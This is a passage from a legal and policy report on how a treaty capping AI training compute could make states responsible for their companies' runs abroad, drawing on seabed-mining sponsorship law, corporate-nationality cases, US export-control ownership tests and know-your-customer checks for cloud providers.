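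The standard becomes stricter as the activity becomes riskier, and measures that were once sufficient can become inadequate as knowledge advances. The sponsor must also take plausible signs of danger seriously before the science is settled. A similar duty for AI would require more of A as models became more capable, so A could not rely forever on a law written when 10^26 operations was an unusually large training run.

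A claimant who wants compensation from a sponsor must prove that the sponsor failed in its duties, that damage occurred, and that the failure caused the damage. The Chamber would not presume the causal link, and it refused to make a sponsor pay whatever a bankrupt company could not. If the sponsor has been diligent and the company has no money, the damage may go uncompensated, so the Chamber suggested a trust fund. A sponsor that fails in its duties breaches international law even if its company does no damage, but in that case it owes no compensation.

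Sponsors also have "direct obligations", such as helping the Authority supervise the company. A state that breaks one cannot use the exemption that protects a sponsor from liability for its company's failures.

The Chamber applied the general rules equally to rich and poor sponsoring states because it feared that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in poorer ones to get weaker regulation. It warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". An AI developer would have the same reason to put its subsidiary in B if B had easier obligations than A. Giving both states the same obligations would remove only part of that incentive, since B might still have no inspectors.

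### The Metals Company turns to the United States

The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, has been testing this system since 2025. It owns Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. NORI signed a 15-year exploration contract with the Authority in July 2011. Commercial mining cannot begin until there is a mining code, which the Authority has been working on since 2014.

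The United States has never joined UNCLOS. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed, including in international waters, under a 1980 American law. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) writes that TMC's lobbying appears to have led to the order's provisions on international waters. TMC's American subsidiary, TMC USA, then applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permission to explore and mine. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the applications cover many of the areas where TMC's subsidiaries already hold contracts from the Authority.

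Nauru could profit from this change of route. It revised its agreement with TMC in May 2025. Duncan Currie, a lawyer for a coalition that campaigns against deep-sea mining, said the new agreement would pay Nauru between $265 million and $515 million once TMC mined under American law. RNZ's *Nauru could earn millions after backing US deep sea mining pathway* (2025) quotes him as saying that this gives countries an incentive to break international law. The agreement at least gives Nauru a financial reason to be lenient with a company it has a duty to supervise.

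The Authority's council responded in July 2025 by asking for information from contractors that might be breaking their contracts. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) reports that NORI called the council's decision unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority told NORI that it was one of two contractors under particular scrutiny and gave it until 31 May to answer questions. NORI instead sued the Authority on 5 June and asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry. On 18 July the Chamber let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions.

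Two days later the council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years. Many members stressed that the inquiry was a separate matter, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Louisa Casson of Greenpeace International said in a statement quoted by Mongabay that the decision cast doubt on the Authority's ability to enforce its existing rules. The extension allowed TMC to keep its rights under the international system while it sought American permits to work outside it.

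NOAA had certified TMC USA's exploration application by the end of September, a step that comes before granting the licence. Conservation groups sued on 30 September because NOAA had not published the relevant documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). TMC expects a decision on both the exploration licence and the mining permit by mid-December 2026 (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

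It is unclear which state would be in breach if TMC USA starts work. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, and lawyers dispute whether customary law forbids it to issue the permits. *Are UNCLOS States Parties Ready to Meet their Obligation to Ensure* (2026), a blog post from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, argues that Canada, which is a party, must restrain TMC USA because Article 139 covers foreign companies that a state's nationals effectively control.

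The 2011 opinion makes that argument harder to make. The Chamber read Article 139 as addressed to sponsoring states, and Canada does not sponsor TMC USA. But the Chamber read it that way because it assumed companies could mine only with a sponsor. American permits would undermine that assumption, so a court might now read the article more broadly. In July 2026, members of the Authority discussed asking the Chamber for a new opinion, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

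Nauru and Tonga are easier to hold to account because both are sponsors. The Centre for International Law notes that they may have to show they exercised due diligence, whereas Deep Sea Minerals, another applicant for American permits, has no sponsor. A company that never joined the system would thus face less international scrutiny than one that joined and then looked for a way out.

Other states could still make mining difficult, because the American applicants depend on foreign ships and engineers. TMC USA has an agreement with Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore company. Greenpeace (2026) argues that governments must stop their companies from taking part. UiT lists possible suppliers and partners from more than a dozen UNCLOS members. However, most members have not begun to write their duty under Article 139 into national law.

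An AI developer could similarly set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty and get a licence for the run there. If the treaty imposed duties only on states that had agreed to sponsor a developer, A might have none. Negotiators could avoid this by basing the duty on nationality and control from the start and by saying whether it covers suppliers. They would also have to define control, which the Authority's members have debated for years without agreeing on a test.

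### Three possible promises

In the invented run, much depends on the wording. Suppose A and the state making the claim have both joined a treaty that limits training runs to 10^26 operations and covers A's companies abroad and their subsidiaries. The run in C uses 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

Under a guarantee, A promises that none of its companies will exceed the limit. A is in breach as soon as the run passes 10^26 operations, on about day 86, even if A did not know about the run. A could plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that makes compliance impossible. But under Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state cannot use this defence if it has assumed the risk of the event, as A arguably did by giving a guarantee.

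The claimant would still have to prove the size of the run. The 15,000 chips reach 10^26 operations in 90 days only if they do useful work at least 38.1% of the time. A would therefore be in breach at 39% but not at 38%. Electricity bills are unlikely to show a difference that small, so the case could depend on logs held by the operator or the developer. If A refused to obtain the developer's logs, a court might draw conclusions from other evidence, as the ICJ did in *Corfu Channel*.

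If A promised only to take reasonable measures, three versions of the story would probably end differently:

- A licenses developers and audits their records, but the developer hides the run behind a convincing shell company. A is not in breach.
- A's intelligence service discovers the run on day 20 and the government does nothing. A is in breach. Only 2.3 × 10^25 operations were complete by then, and an order to the directors would probably have kept the run below the limit.
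- A has a good law but no inspectors. A is probably in breach, but compensation is unlikely. If inspectors would have had only a 20% chance of finding the run, the claimant cannot show that hiring them would have prevented it.

The treaty's wording also affects when A is in breach. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to *prevent* an event only when the event occurs. If the treaty instead requires A to adopt laws and supervise its developers, A can be in breach before anybody starts a run. Other governments could then complain while the run could still be prevented.

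A promise to make such runs a crime is the least demanding for A. It is close to what the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for citizens abroad. A claimant can check whether A has kept the promise just by reading A's statutes. Once A has passed the law, a violation by the developer does not put A in breach unless A refuses in bad faith to enforce the law. If A has not passed it, A is in breach even if no company ever attempts a large run.

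| A's promise | Is A in breach because of the run in C? | What the claimant must prove | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the result | Yes | The size of the run and the developer's link to A | Stop the run or delete the model; compensation for any proven loss |
| Take reasonable measures | Only if A was careless | The run, what A knew or should have known, and what it could have done | Proper supervision; compensation only if A's failure caused a loss |
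| Make the run a crime | No, if A has passed the law and enforces it in good faith | A missing or defective law, or a refusal in bad faith to enforce it | Pass or repair the law; prosecute |

C would be in breach only if it had joined the treaty and failed to meet its own duties. The treaty binds states, so the developer would not be in breach, but it could face penalties under A's law.

### What A would have to do afterwards

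A state in breach must end the breach, if it is continuing, and make full reparation. The Articles list three forms of reparation: restitution (restoring the earlier situation), compensation, and satisfaction (such as an apology). For a training run, restitution would mean deleting the weights and every saved copy. This is possible while the weights are only on the developer's own servers, but not after the developer has published them.

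Compensation would be difficult to get under any of the three promises, since an unused model may have caused no measurable loss. HSF Kramer note that, on climate change, the ICJ said a claimant can establish a state's responsibility without proving causation, but must prove causation to get reparation. Under Article 48, any party to a treaty that protects a common interest can demand that A stop the breach and promise not to repeat it, even if that party has lost nothing. That party can take A to court only if A has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

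Other governments may care more about their own freedom to respond. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach can allow every other party to suspend its obligations if the breach radically changes the position of all the parties. A guarantee would therefore endanger the treaty, because if one company hid a run from an honest government, rivals could use that run as a legal reason to start their own. A promise to take reasonable measures would avoid this danger, but rivals would have to accept some forbidden runs for which no state was responsible.

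Because it is hard to prove that a state was careless, negotiators could add fixed duties, like the direct obligations of states that sponsor seabed mining. A company's home state might have to license every large developer, hand over the developer's records within ten days of a complaint, and order the deletion of any model that exceeded the limit. If the state missed the deadline for the records, the claimant could prove a breach without having to show carelessness.

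## How to decide which country a company belongs to

A treaty that makes A responsible for its companies must define which companies those are. International law has no single test for every purpose, and governments choose among four tests. The table applies all four to the subsidiary in B, which the developer in A wholly owns.

| Test | What decides the company's nationality | The subsidiary in B |
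|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | The law under which it was registered | B |
| Headquarters | The place from which managers run it | B if its directors make real decisions there, otherwise A |
| Ownership | The nationality of whoever holds most of the shares | A |
| Control | The nationality of whoever can direct its decisions, through votes, contracts or the right to appoint directors | A |

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance run their businesses from China, but their parent companies are registered in the Cayman Islands, a British territory. Under a strict incorporation test, Britain might be responsible for all three. ByteDance has said that international investors own about 60% of it, so an ownership test might not make it Chinese either. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, and Cayman parents get around this by controlling some of their Chinese operating companies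 through contracts instead of shares. A control test would capture that link, which an ownership test would miss.

Courts have used the control test mainly in wartime. In *Daimler v Continental Tyre* (1916), Britain's House of Lords held that a company registered in England could still be an enemy if enemies controlled it. The directors of the company in the case were German, and Germans owned all but one of its shares.

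### Barcelona Traction

The best-known judgment on corporate nationality concerns Barcelona Traction, a power company that was registered in Toronto in 1911 and had its head office there. According to the International Court of Justice (1970), it supplied electricity in Catalonia through Canadian and Spanish subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain for compensation, saying that Belgians owned most of the shares.

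The International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim by 15 votes to 1 in *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). It distinguished a company's rights from its shareholders' interests. Spain's measures may have cost the shareholders money, but any wrong was done to the company, so only the company's own state could normally bring a claim. Belgium could have sued over a breach of the shareholders' direct rights, such as the right to a declared dividend, but it had not alleged one. The judges also worried that if every shareholder's state could sue, governments would face many competing claims over companies whose shares changed hands daily. Canada, the company's own state, had stopped pressing the case years earlier, so the shareholders received no compensation.

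The Court relied on where the company was incorporated and had its registered office. But it also noted that the company had kept its accounts and share register in Canada and held board meetings there for many years. It therefore did not have to decide whether a company belongs to the country where it is incorporated if it has only a mailbox there.

The judgment concerns diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up the claim of its own national against another state. If C confiscated the rent the subsidiary had paid in advance, B could normally bring the claim and A could not. The judgment does not decide whether A may, or must, forbid the subsidiary from training a model.

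Even for diplomatic protection, the International Law Commission has since proposed an exception. Under Article 9 of its 2006 articles, a company belongs to another state if nationals of that state control it, it does no substantial business where it is registered, and both its management and its financial control are in that state. A subsidiary that exists only to sign a rental contract would probably meet all three conditions and belong to A. *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection* (Enabulele and Ewere, 2013) interprets *Barcelona Traction* itself as making incorporation sufficient on its own.

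### The Soviet pipeline and the Sensor case

The American attempt to stop the Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 raised the question of whether a state may directly regulate its companies' foreign subsidiaries. The original ban followed the imposition of martial law in Poland in December 1981 and applied only to American companies. The dispute began when the United States extended the ban to their subsidiaries abroad.

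Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Dallas company, had a contract to supply compressors for the pipeline. The French government ordered it to deliver, and the first compressors left Le Havre in August. The US Commerce Department cut Dresser France off from American goods and technology in response. The subsidiary had to break either French or American law, and its parent could not protect it from either government.

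The European Community cited *Barcelona Traction* in its protest to argue that companies registered in Europe were European. This stretched the judgment, which was about diplomatic protection. Still, the United States had no judgment in which the Court held that share ownership gave it power over a foreign company.

A Dutch court addressed the question that September. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent in Houston, had agreed to sell geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, to a French company for use in the Soviet Union. Sensor then refused to deliver because of the American ban, and the French buyer sued in The Hague.

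The president of the district court held that Dutch law governed the contract, but that he could take the American ban into account if international law allowed it. He considered three grounds for jurisdiction:

- **Nationality:** Sensor was Dutch, because it was registered under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands. In a treaty of 1956, the United States had itself agreed to recognise Dutch companies on the basis of the law under which they were formed.
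- **Protection of vital interests:** The ban served American foreign policy, which was not the kind of security interest that this ground protects.
- **Effects:** A Dutch company's sale to a French buyer, for use in the Soviet Union, had no direct and unlawful effect inside the United States.

He ordered Sensor to deliver. By the same reasoning, a court in B could order the subsidiary to honour its rental contract even though A had forbidden the run. The nationality argument would apply even to a shell company, but B's courts might be less sympathetic to one than to a working manufacturer like Sensor.

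### American rules on subsidiaries today

The United States still regulates some foreign subsidiaries directly. Its embargo on Cuba covers companies anywhere that Americans own or control. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves to comply with the embargo, then put them back because Canadian law forbade it to follow the embargo.

Other American rules, such as the sanctions on Iran, place the penalty or the duty on the American parent rather than the subsidiary. A parent can still be caught between two governments, as Fruehauf was in 1965, but the United States has a much stronger claim over a company registered there.

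For foreign customers, BIS increasingly relies on the ultimate parent test, which follows the chain of control up to the ultimate parent and looks at where that parent is headquartered. Because the remote access rule places the licence requirement on whoever supplies the chips, BIS does not have to give orders to a Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary.

The test can also help a company, since it determines which subsidiaries qualify for the exemption for American companies in Malaysia and the four other countries. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS now applies a similar test to chip designers when deciding how a factory can show that their designs are not restricted.

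BIS requires sellers to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, which is more than the test itself covers. A company with its headquarters in Singapore, Singaporean managers and a 30% Chinese shareholder may have no Chinese parent. But if it turns out to have a hidden Chinese parent, a seller who never asked about the shareholder could have trouble proving that it did not know.

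### The 50% rule and the ultimate parent test

The 50% rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own at least half of, and ownership is the only test. Previously, the restrictions did not automatically apply to a new subsidiary set up by a blacklisted company. Holland & Knight explains that the rule counts owners on certain other American lists as well as those on the Entity List.

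BIS adds together the shares of different listed owners, and it follows ownership down a chain one step at a time. If a listed company owns half of company X, and X owns half of company Y, the rule covers Y because each link in the chain reaches 50%, even though multiplying the shares gives the listed company only a quarter of Y.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same customer. Each customer in the table is a Malaysian company headquartered in Malaysia, and "listed" means on the Entity List.

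| Who owns the Malaysian company | Ultimate parent test | 50% rule |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted Chinese company, 100% | Covered | Not covered |
| A listed Chinese company, 100% | Covered | Covered |
| Two listed Chinese companies, 25% each; Malaysians who run it, 50% | Probably not covered | Covered |
| A listed Chinese company, 49%; Malaysians who run it, 51% | Probably not covered | Not covered, though BIS treats a large minority stake as a warning sign |
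| A listed company from a country without a US arms embargo, 100% | Not covered | Covered |

The 50% rule sets a definite number, which a seller can check if it has reliable records. That also makes the rule easy to avoid. An owner with exactly 50% can sell 1% to a friendly investor and keep running the company. Under the ultimate parent test, that sale might not change which country the company belongs to, but officials and sellers would have to judge who was actually in charge.

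The 50% rule is not in force, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has extended its one-year suspension through 10 January 2027. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) leaves the public's comments on the rule for a later decision. If BIS does nothing more, the rule will apply again in January 2027. The remote access rule has no such end date, so for now the ultimate parent test matters more to a company that wants to rent chips.

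### Manus

Manus, the AI agent company that Meta tried to buy, began in Wuhan and Beijing. In the summer of 2025, it moved its headquarters to Singapore and dismantled its operations in China. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that Meta completed the purchase that December. By then Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and an American owner.

China's government still treated Meta's purchase of Manus as a foreign investment in a Chinese business. Its one-line order of April 2026 prohibited "foreign investment in Manus" (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026). Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law" (MLex, *China orders Meta to unwind Manus deal amid tech transfer concerns*, 2026).

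O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that China's order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. The law firm infers that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the corporate structure. China could have investigated under its controls on technology exports or data transfers, but neither would have let it reverse a change of ownership. It instead used its 2021 rules on screening foreign investment, which it had never before used to undo a completed deal.

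The order had force partly because two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, were in China. The government had barred them from leaving since March, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). A founder who had already left China for good, with family and savings abroad, would have been harder to pressure.

Meta complied, and from the beginning of June it shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). By July Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder (Dina, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder*, 2026). In October Manus's newly independent parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent also taking part. AsiaOne's *Manus raises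 more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that Manus had reportedly considered a joint venture registered in China, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong.

China in effect used a fifth test, the origin of a company's founders and technology. If A used the same test for a training limit, the developer could not escape the limit by moving its headquarters to B. But it is unclear when a company would stop belonging to A. A developer might have founders from A, engineers from B and a model built on software from several other countries, and each of those states could claim the company.

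### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has never openly changed its nationality, but there is a dispute about whether Chinese companies back it. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne cites two unnamed people who said a former Megaspeed executive had business dealings and investment ties with Chinese technology companies, including Tencent and Alibaba. Singapore company filings show that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed.

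The New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that the former executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Reuters could not verify this, and China has denied it. Megaspeed has denied illegally diverting chips to China.

None of this shows that Megaspeed is Chinese under any of the four tests. A lender does not own a borrower, and the financing in the filings went to another company. A loan can still give substantial control, for example if the contract lets the lender approve large purchases or demand early repayment. To check for such terms, officials would have to read the loan agreement, which companies rarely publish.

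If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were in China, anyone selling it advanced chips would need a licence, even if all of its customers were Singaporean. If Megaspeed is truly Singaporean, a seller would still need a licence because the company is in Singapore, and since November 2026 the remote access rule has also required sellers to consider its customers. The new rule makes the company's nationality less important, because its customers can also trigger a licence requirement.

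### Dual nationals and remote staff

States also use nationality to regulate the people who carry out a training run. Each state decides who its citizens are, and under a 1930 Hague convention, a person with two nationalities may count as a national of both states. An engineer who is a citizen of both A and C could therefore face prison in A for work that C requested.

The International Court of Justice has limited what a state can do on the basis of a thin connection like this, but again only for diplomatic protection. In *Nottebohm* (1955), Liechtenstein sued Guatemala on behalf of a German-born businessman who had lived in Guatemala for decades and had become a citizen of Liechtenstein in 1939. The Court held that Guatemala did not have to accept the claim, because he had no real link with Liechtenstein. It did not bar Liechtenstein from making rules for him.

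People can also change nationality to suit their work. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, was an American citizen for years. After the United States began restricting Americans' work for China's chip industry, AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. An engineer could give up A's citizenship before joining a forbidden training run, although changing citizenship usually takes longer than registering a company.

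More than one state can claim jurisdiction over an engineer who works remotely. Suppose the engineer is a citizen of state F, lives in state G and logs in to the chips in C for the developer in A. F can claim jurisdiction based on nationality, and G based on territory. A's ban on its own citizens would not cover this engineer, but A could order the developer to close the engineer's account, since the developer is responsible for what its staff do on its behalf. If the engineer worked for the subsidiary in B, A would have to either establish authority over the subsidiary first or act through the parent.

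### The order on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted access to finished models by nationality. It ordered the American company Anthropic to prevent any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to create cybersecurity threats. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, and that this was the first use of US export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

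Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. HSF Kramer explains that Anthropic's access controls at the time could not limit use to US citizens. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because many foreigners live in the United States and many Americans live abroad.

US export law has a "deemed export" rule for foreigners inside the country. Giving them controlled technology counts as an export to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so someone who was born in Iran and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. The rule exempts permanent residents of the United States. Baker McKenzie, which had not seen the order, expected it to rest partly on this rule. If the order did limit access to US citizens, it was stricter than the rule.

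The department authorised access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it might collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access.

If a company does not know who its users are, a rule based on individual nationality can therefore affect far more people than it applies to. A ban on A's nationals working on runs in C would be easier to apply, because a developer knows its few hundred engineers much better than Anthropic knew its customers.

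### Evasion and conflict

Incorporation is the easiest test to avoid, since a developer can register a company in another country within days. It also causes the least conflict between countries, because a company normally has only one place of registration. Headquarters are harder to move. Manus moved its headquarters in one summer, but this would be much harder for a developer with thousands of employees, unless officials accepted an address and a few board meetings as a headquarters.

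Control is the hardest of the four usual tests to avoid honestly. The developer in A can reduce its shareholding in the subsidiary to 49%, or to nothing, but it would still meet a control test unless it let somebody else decide whether to train the model and who gets the weights. It could hide its control behind loans and side agreements, and the authorities would then need evidence from inside the companies. China's test of origin is even harder to avoid, because a company cannot change where it began, but the test is too vague for a treaty.

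The control test also causes the most conflict, because the state whose nationals control a company and the state that registered it can give it opposite orders. How serious the conflict becomes depends on how a government uses the test. The United States provoked its allies when it gave orders to their companies over the pipeline. Fining an American parent provokes them less, although requiring foreign suppliers to get licences can still cause resentment.

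A shared limit would remove much of this conflict. France ordered Dresser France to deliver because France wanted the pipeline. If A and B had both promised to prevent training runs above 10^26 operations, both could claim the subsidiary, but they would give it the same order. A treaty could therefore make both the state where a company is registered and the state from which it is controlled responsible. It would have to specify which of them acts first, or each might wait for the other.

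Negotiators could go further and count minority shareholders. The 2024 American law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary if persons from such a country hold at least 20% of it. Under a general rule with that threshold, one developer could have up to five home states through its shareholders alone, and most of them would have little power over its decisions. Control is a better basis for a duty to stop a training run. The choice of test matters most when B has not joined the treaty, because a control test would still make A responsible for stopping the subsidiary, while an incorporation test would leave no home state with that duty.

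## Whether cloud providers can tell who is training what

Most controls on a rented training run depend on what the data centre's operator knows. Under the remote access rule, the operator has to find out whether a customer's parent company is Chinese. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, somebody has to know how many operations the customer has performed. The operator can estimate that number fairly well from its own machines and bills, but it relies largely on customers to tell it who they are.

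### Customer checks borrowed from banking

Banks have long had to identify their customers, under rules known as know-your-customer (KYC). Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the United States place a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations, at first around the level of GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. It reviews the threshold regularly as training methods change.
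2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its registration papers, tax number and list of directors. It also identifies every beneficial owner, a person who holds at least 25% of the company or has substantial control over it. The provider checks these details against government registers and asks what the chips are for and whether the customer will sublet them.
3. The provider keeps records of the customers it accepts and refuses, and watches for use that does not fit the stated purpose.
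4. It reports high-risk customers to the government. Warning signs include a place on a US blacklist, unexplained funding, large data flows to or from a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.
5. It refuses or cuts off customers that the law bars.

In the invented case, the operator would know from the contract that the rental was large enough to warrant a check. If the subsidiary in B answered honestly, the operator could use its ownership papers to trace it to the developer in A before the training run began.

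Egan and Heim preferred these checks to a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because they feared a ban would send customers to foreign clouds, where the United States could not see what they were doing.

Banking shows that such duties need enforcement. Between 1972 and 1985, American regulators did little to make banks report large cash transactions, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customers also avoided being reported by splitting their deposits into amounts below the $10,000 threshold. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, but they expected a scheme for compute to be much cheaper per provider because it would cover only a few large companies and a small number of their customers.

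Heim and colleagues develop the idea into a general role for cloud companies as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them on a government's behalf. They would extend the checks to domestic customers and to developers that use data centres owned by their own corporate group. Both extensions matter for a limit on training, because checks on foreigners alone would miss a country's own companies.

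### American law since 2021

On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed an order about foreign hackers who rented American servers. It told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers that trained powerful models. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule that included both requirements.

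Under the proposal, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it, an American provider would have to identify each foreign customer and its beneficial owners, record the internet addresses the customer logged in from, and keep the records for two years. If it could not verify a customer, it would not be allowed to open the account. It would also have to make sure that foreign companies reselling its services ran the same checks, and drop any reseller that failed to correct a problem within 30 days.

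The provider would have to report a foreign customer's training run if the model could be used for cyberattacks, whatever the customer intended. Judging this is much harder than counting chips, because the provider would have to predict what a model could do before it was trained, and report again if that prediction changed during training.

The proposal applied even to training outside the United States. It would have covered the run in C if the operator was American and the developer was not. If the developer and all its beneficial owners were American, the provider would not have had to check anything.

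Gilbert + Tobin expected the rule to come into force in 2024 with few changes. The Commerce Department had still not finished it when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training. In May 2026, Noah Tan was still describing effective customer checks as something future controls on cloud computing would need.

The remote access rule of November 2026 also introduced checks, through the "robust due diligence" that BIS requires of data centres and chip exporters. Because these checks support the licence requirement, they cover where the customer's parent has its headquarters and how much computing capacity the data centre supplies (the threshold is 12,000,000 TPP), but not how many operations the customer performs. According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS already expected exporters, under guidance from earlier in 2026, to identify a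 buyer's ultimate parent before shipping advanced chips. A data centre operator now has to keep checking after the chips arrive, because a new tenant can trigger the licence requirement.

BIS also requires buyers of certain chips sold to China to screen their own customers. This screening is aimed particularly at companies on American blacklists or with links to foreign militaries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

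*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. This limits a provider's dependence on Chinese customers but is a poor test for individual training runs. A provider with $1 billion in yearly revenue could still earn $490 million from China, enough to cover the hypothetical rental more than three times.

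### The Cloud Security Act

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars cloud companies from voluntarily giving the government their customers' content or records, although investigators can demand them through legal process. A provider that suspects a customer of evading export controls may therefore hesitate to tell anyone.

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026 to remove this obstacle. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (IANS, 2026) reports that the bill would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers linked to American adversaries. Reporting would be voluntary, but Moolenaar said the bill would "require" companies to verify their users' identities, which does not match the rest of the article's description.

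A voluntary system works best for providers that already want to cooperate. A provider that reports its largest customer may lose that customer to a competitor that stays silent. The bill also concerns customers linked to adversaries, so it would do little to help identify an American or French company that broke a shared limit on training.

### Rules in Europe and Asia

The EU, Singapore, Malaysia and China regulate parts of this chain, but none appears to impose a general duty on cloud companies to report large training runs.

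The EU's AI Act requires the company that sells a model, not the cloud company that rents out the chips, to estimate how many operations went into training it. A separate 2022 EU directive, NIS2, requires cloud companies to secure their systems and report serious incidents. Neither law requires cloud companies to find out who is training a model.

Singapore has tightened its rules on shell companies. Since June 2025, businesses that set up companies for clients have had to register with the government and check who the clients are. This could help an operator trace a Singaporean subsidiary's owners, although the firm that formed the subsidiary has to do the checking, not the operator.

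Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips, but not to rent them out. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the government also advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed. An operator can apply such a list in minutes, but the owner of a listed company can avoid it by registering a new company.

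China's Cybersecurity Law requires users of many online services to give their real identities, and Chinese cloud companies check their customers. These rules help the Chinese government identify who rents computers inside China. To learn about a training run in Malaysia, the government would have to ask the developer or rely on the registration of technology exports.

### Who the customer is

The company that signs the contract may not be the one that uses the chips. Tan Ai Leng cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian company that received financing from an Alibaba subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf. The chips were in a data centre in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. If the report is right, anyone who checked only Speedmatrix's identity would have found a Malaysian company, and would have had to ask whom it was serving to find Alibaba.

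Ownership registers help only if companies have to report their owners truthfully. When Egan and Heim wrote, the US Treasury was about to require most companies to report their beneficial owners. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Screening software also has gaps. Parker Poe noted in August 2026 that no commercial screening tool could add up the stakes of owners who appeared on different American blacklists.

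The best evidence on how private firms perform such checks comes from firms that set up companies for clients. *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes a field experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company without revealing who owned it, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 of these firms in about 180 countries. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, such firms should establish who the real owner is.

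The researchers varied the emails at random. Some came from apparently harmless customers in rich countries, while others suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international standards, and some offered extra money to avoid the paperwork. The researchers then compared the replies:

- 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.
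- Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.
- Firms that received a reminder of the standards were no more likely to follow them.
- Firms asked for certified documents less often when the customer offered to pay extra.

A developer who wants to avoid checks needs to find only one cloud provider that doesn't make them. If 22% of providers made no checks, and each decided independently, a developer with offers from five would have a 71% chance (1 − 0.78^5) of finding at least one.

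The comparison with formation firms probably overstates how little cloud providers know about their customers. A formation firm sells a cheap product by email, often to somebody it will never meet, whereas a $130 million rental involves lawyers, credit checks and months of negotiation. Few providers have 15,000 chips to spare. The finding about extra payment is more worrying, because a large rental gives the provider a strong reason not to ask questions. In the Malaysian case that Huang and Lin described, the data centre's operator suggested that its customer rent through a local company.

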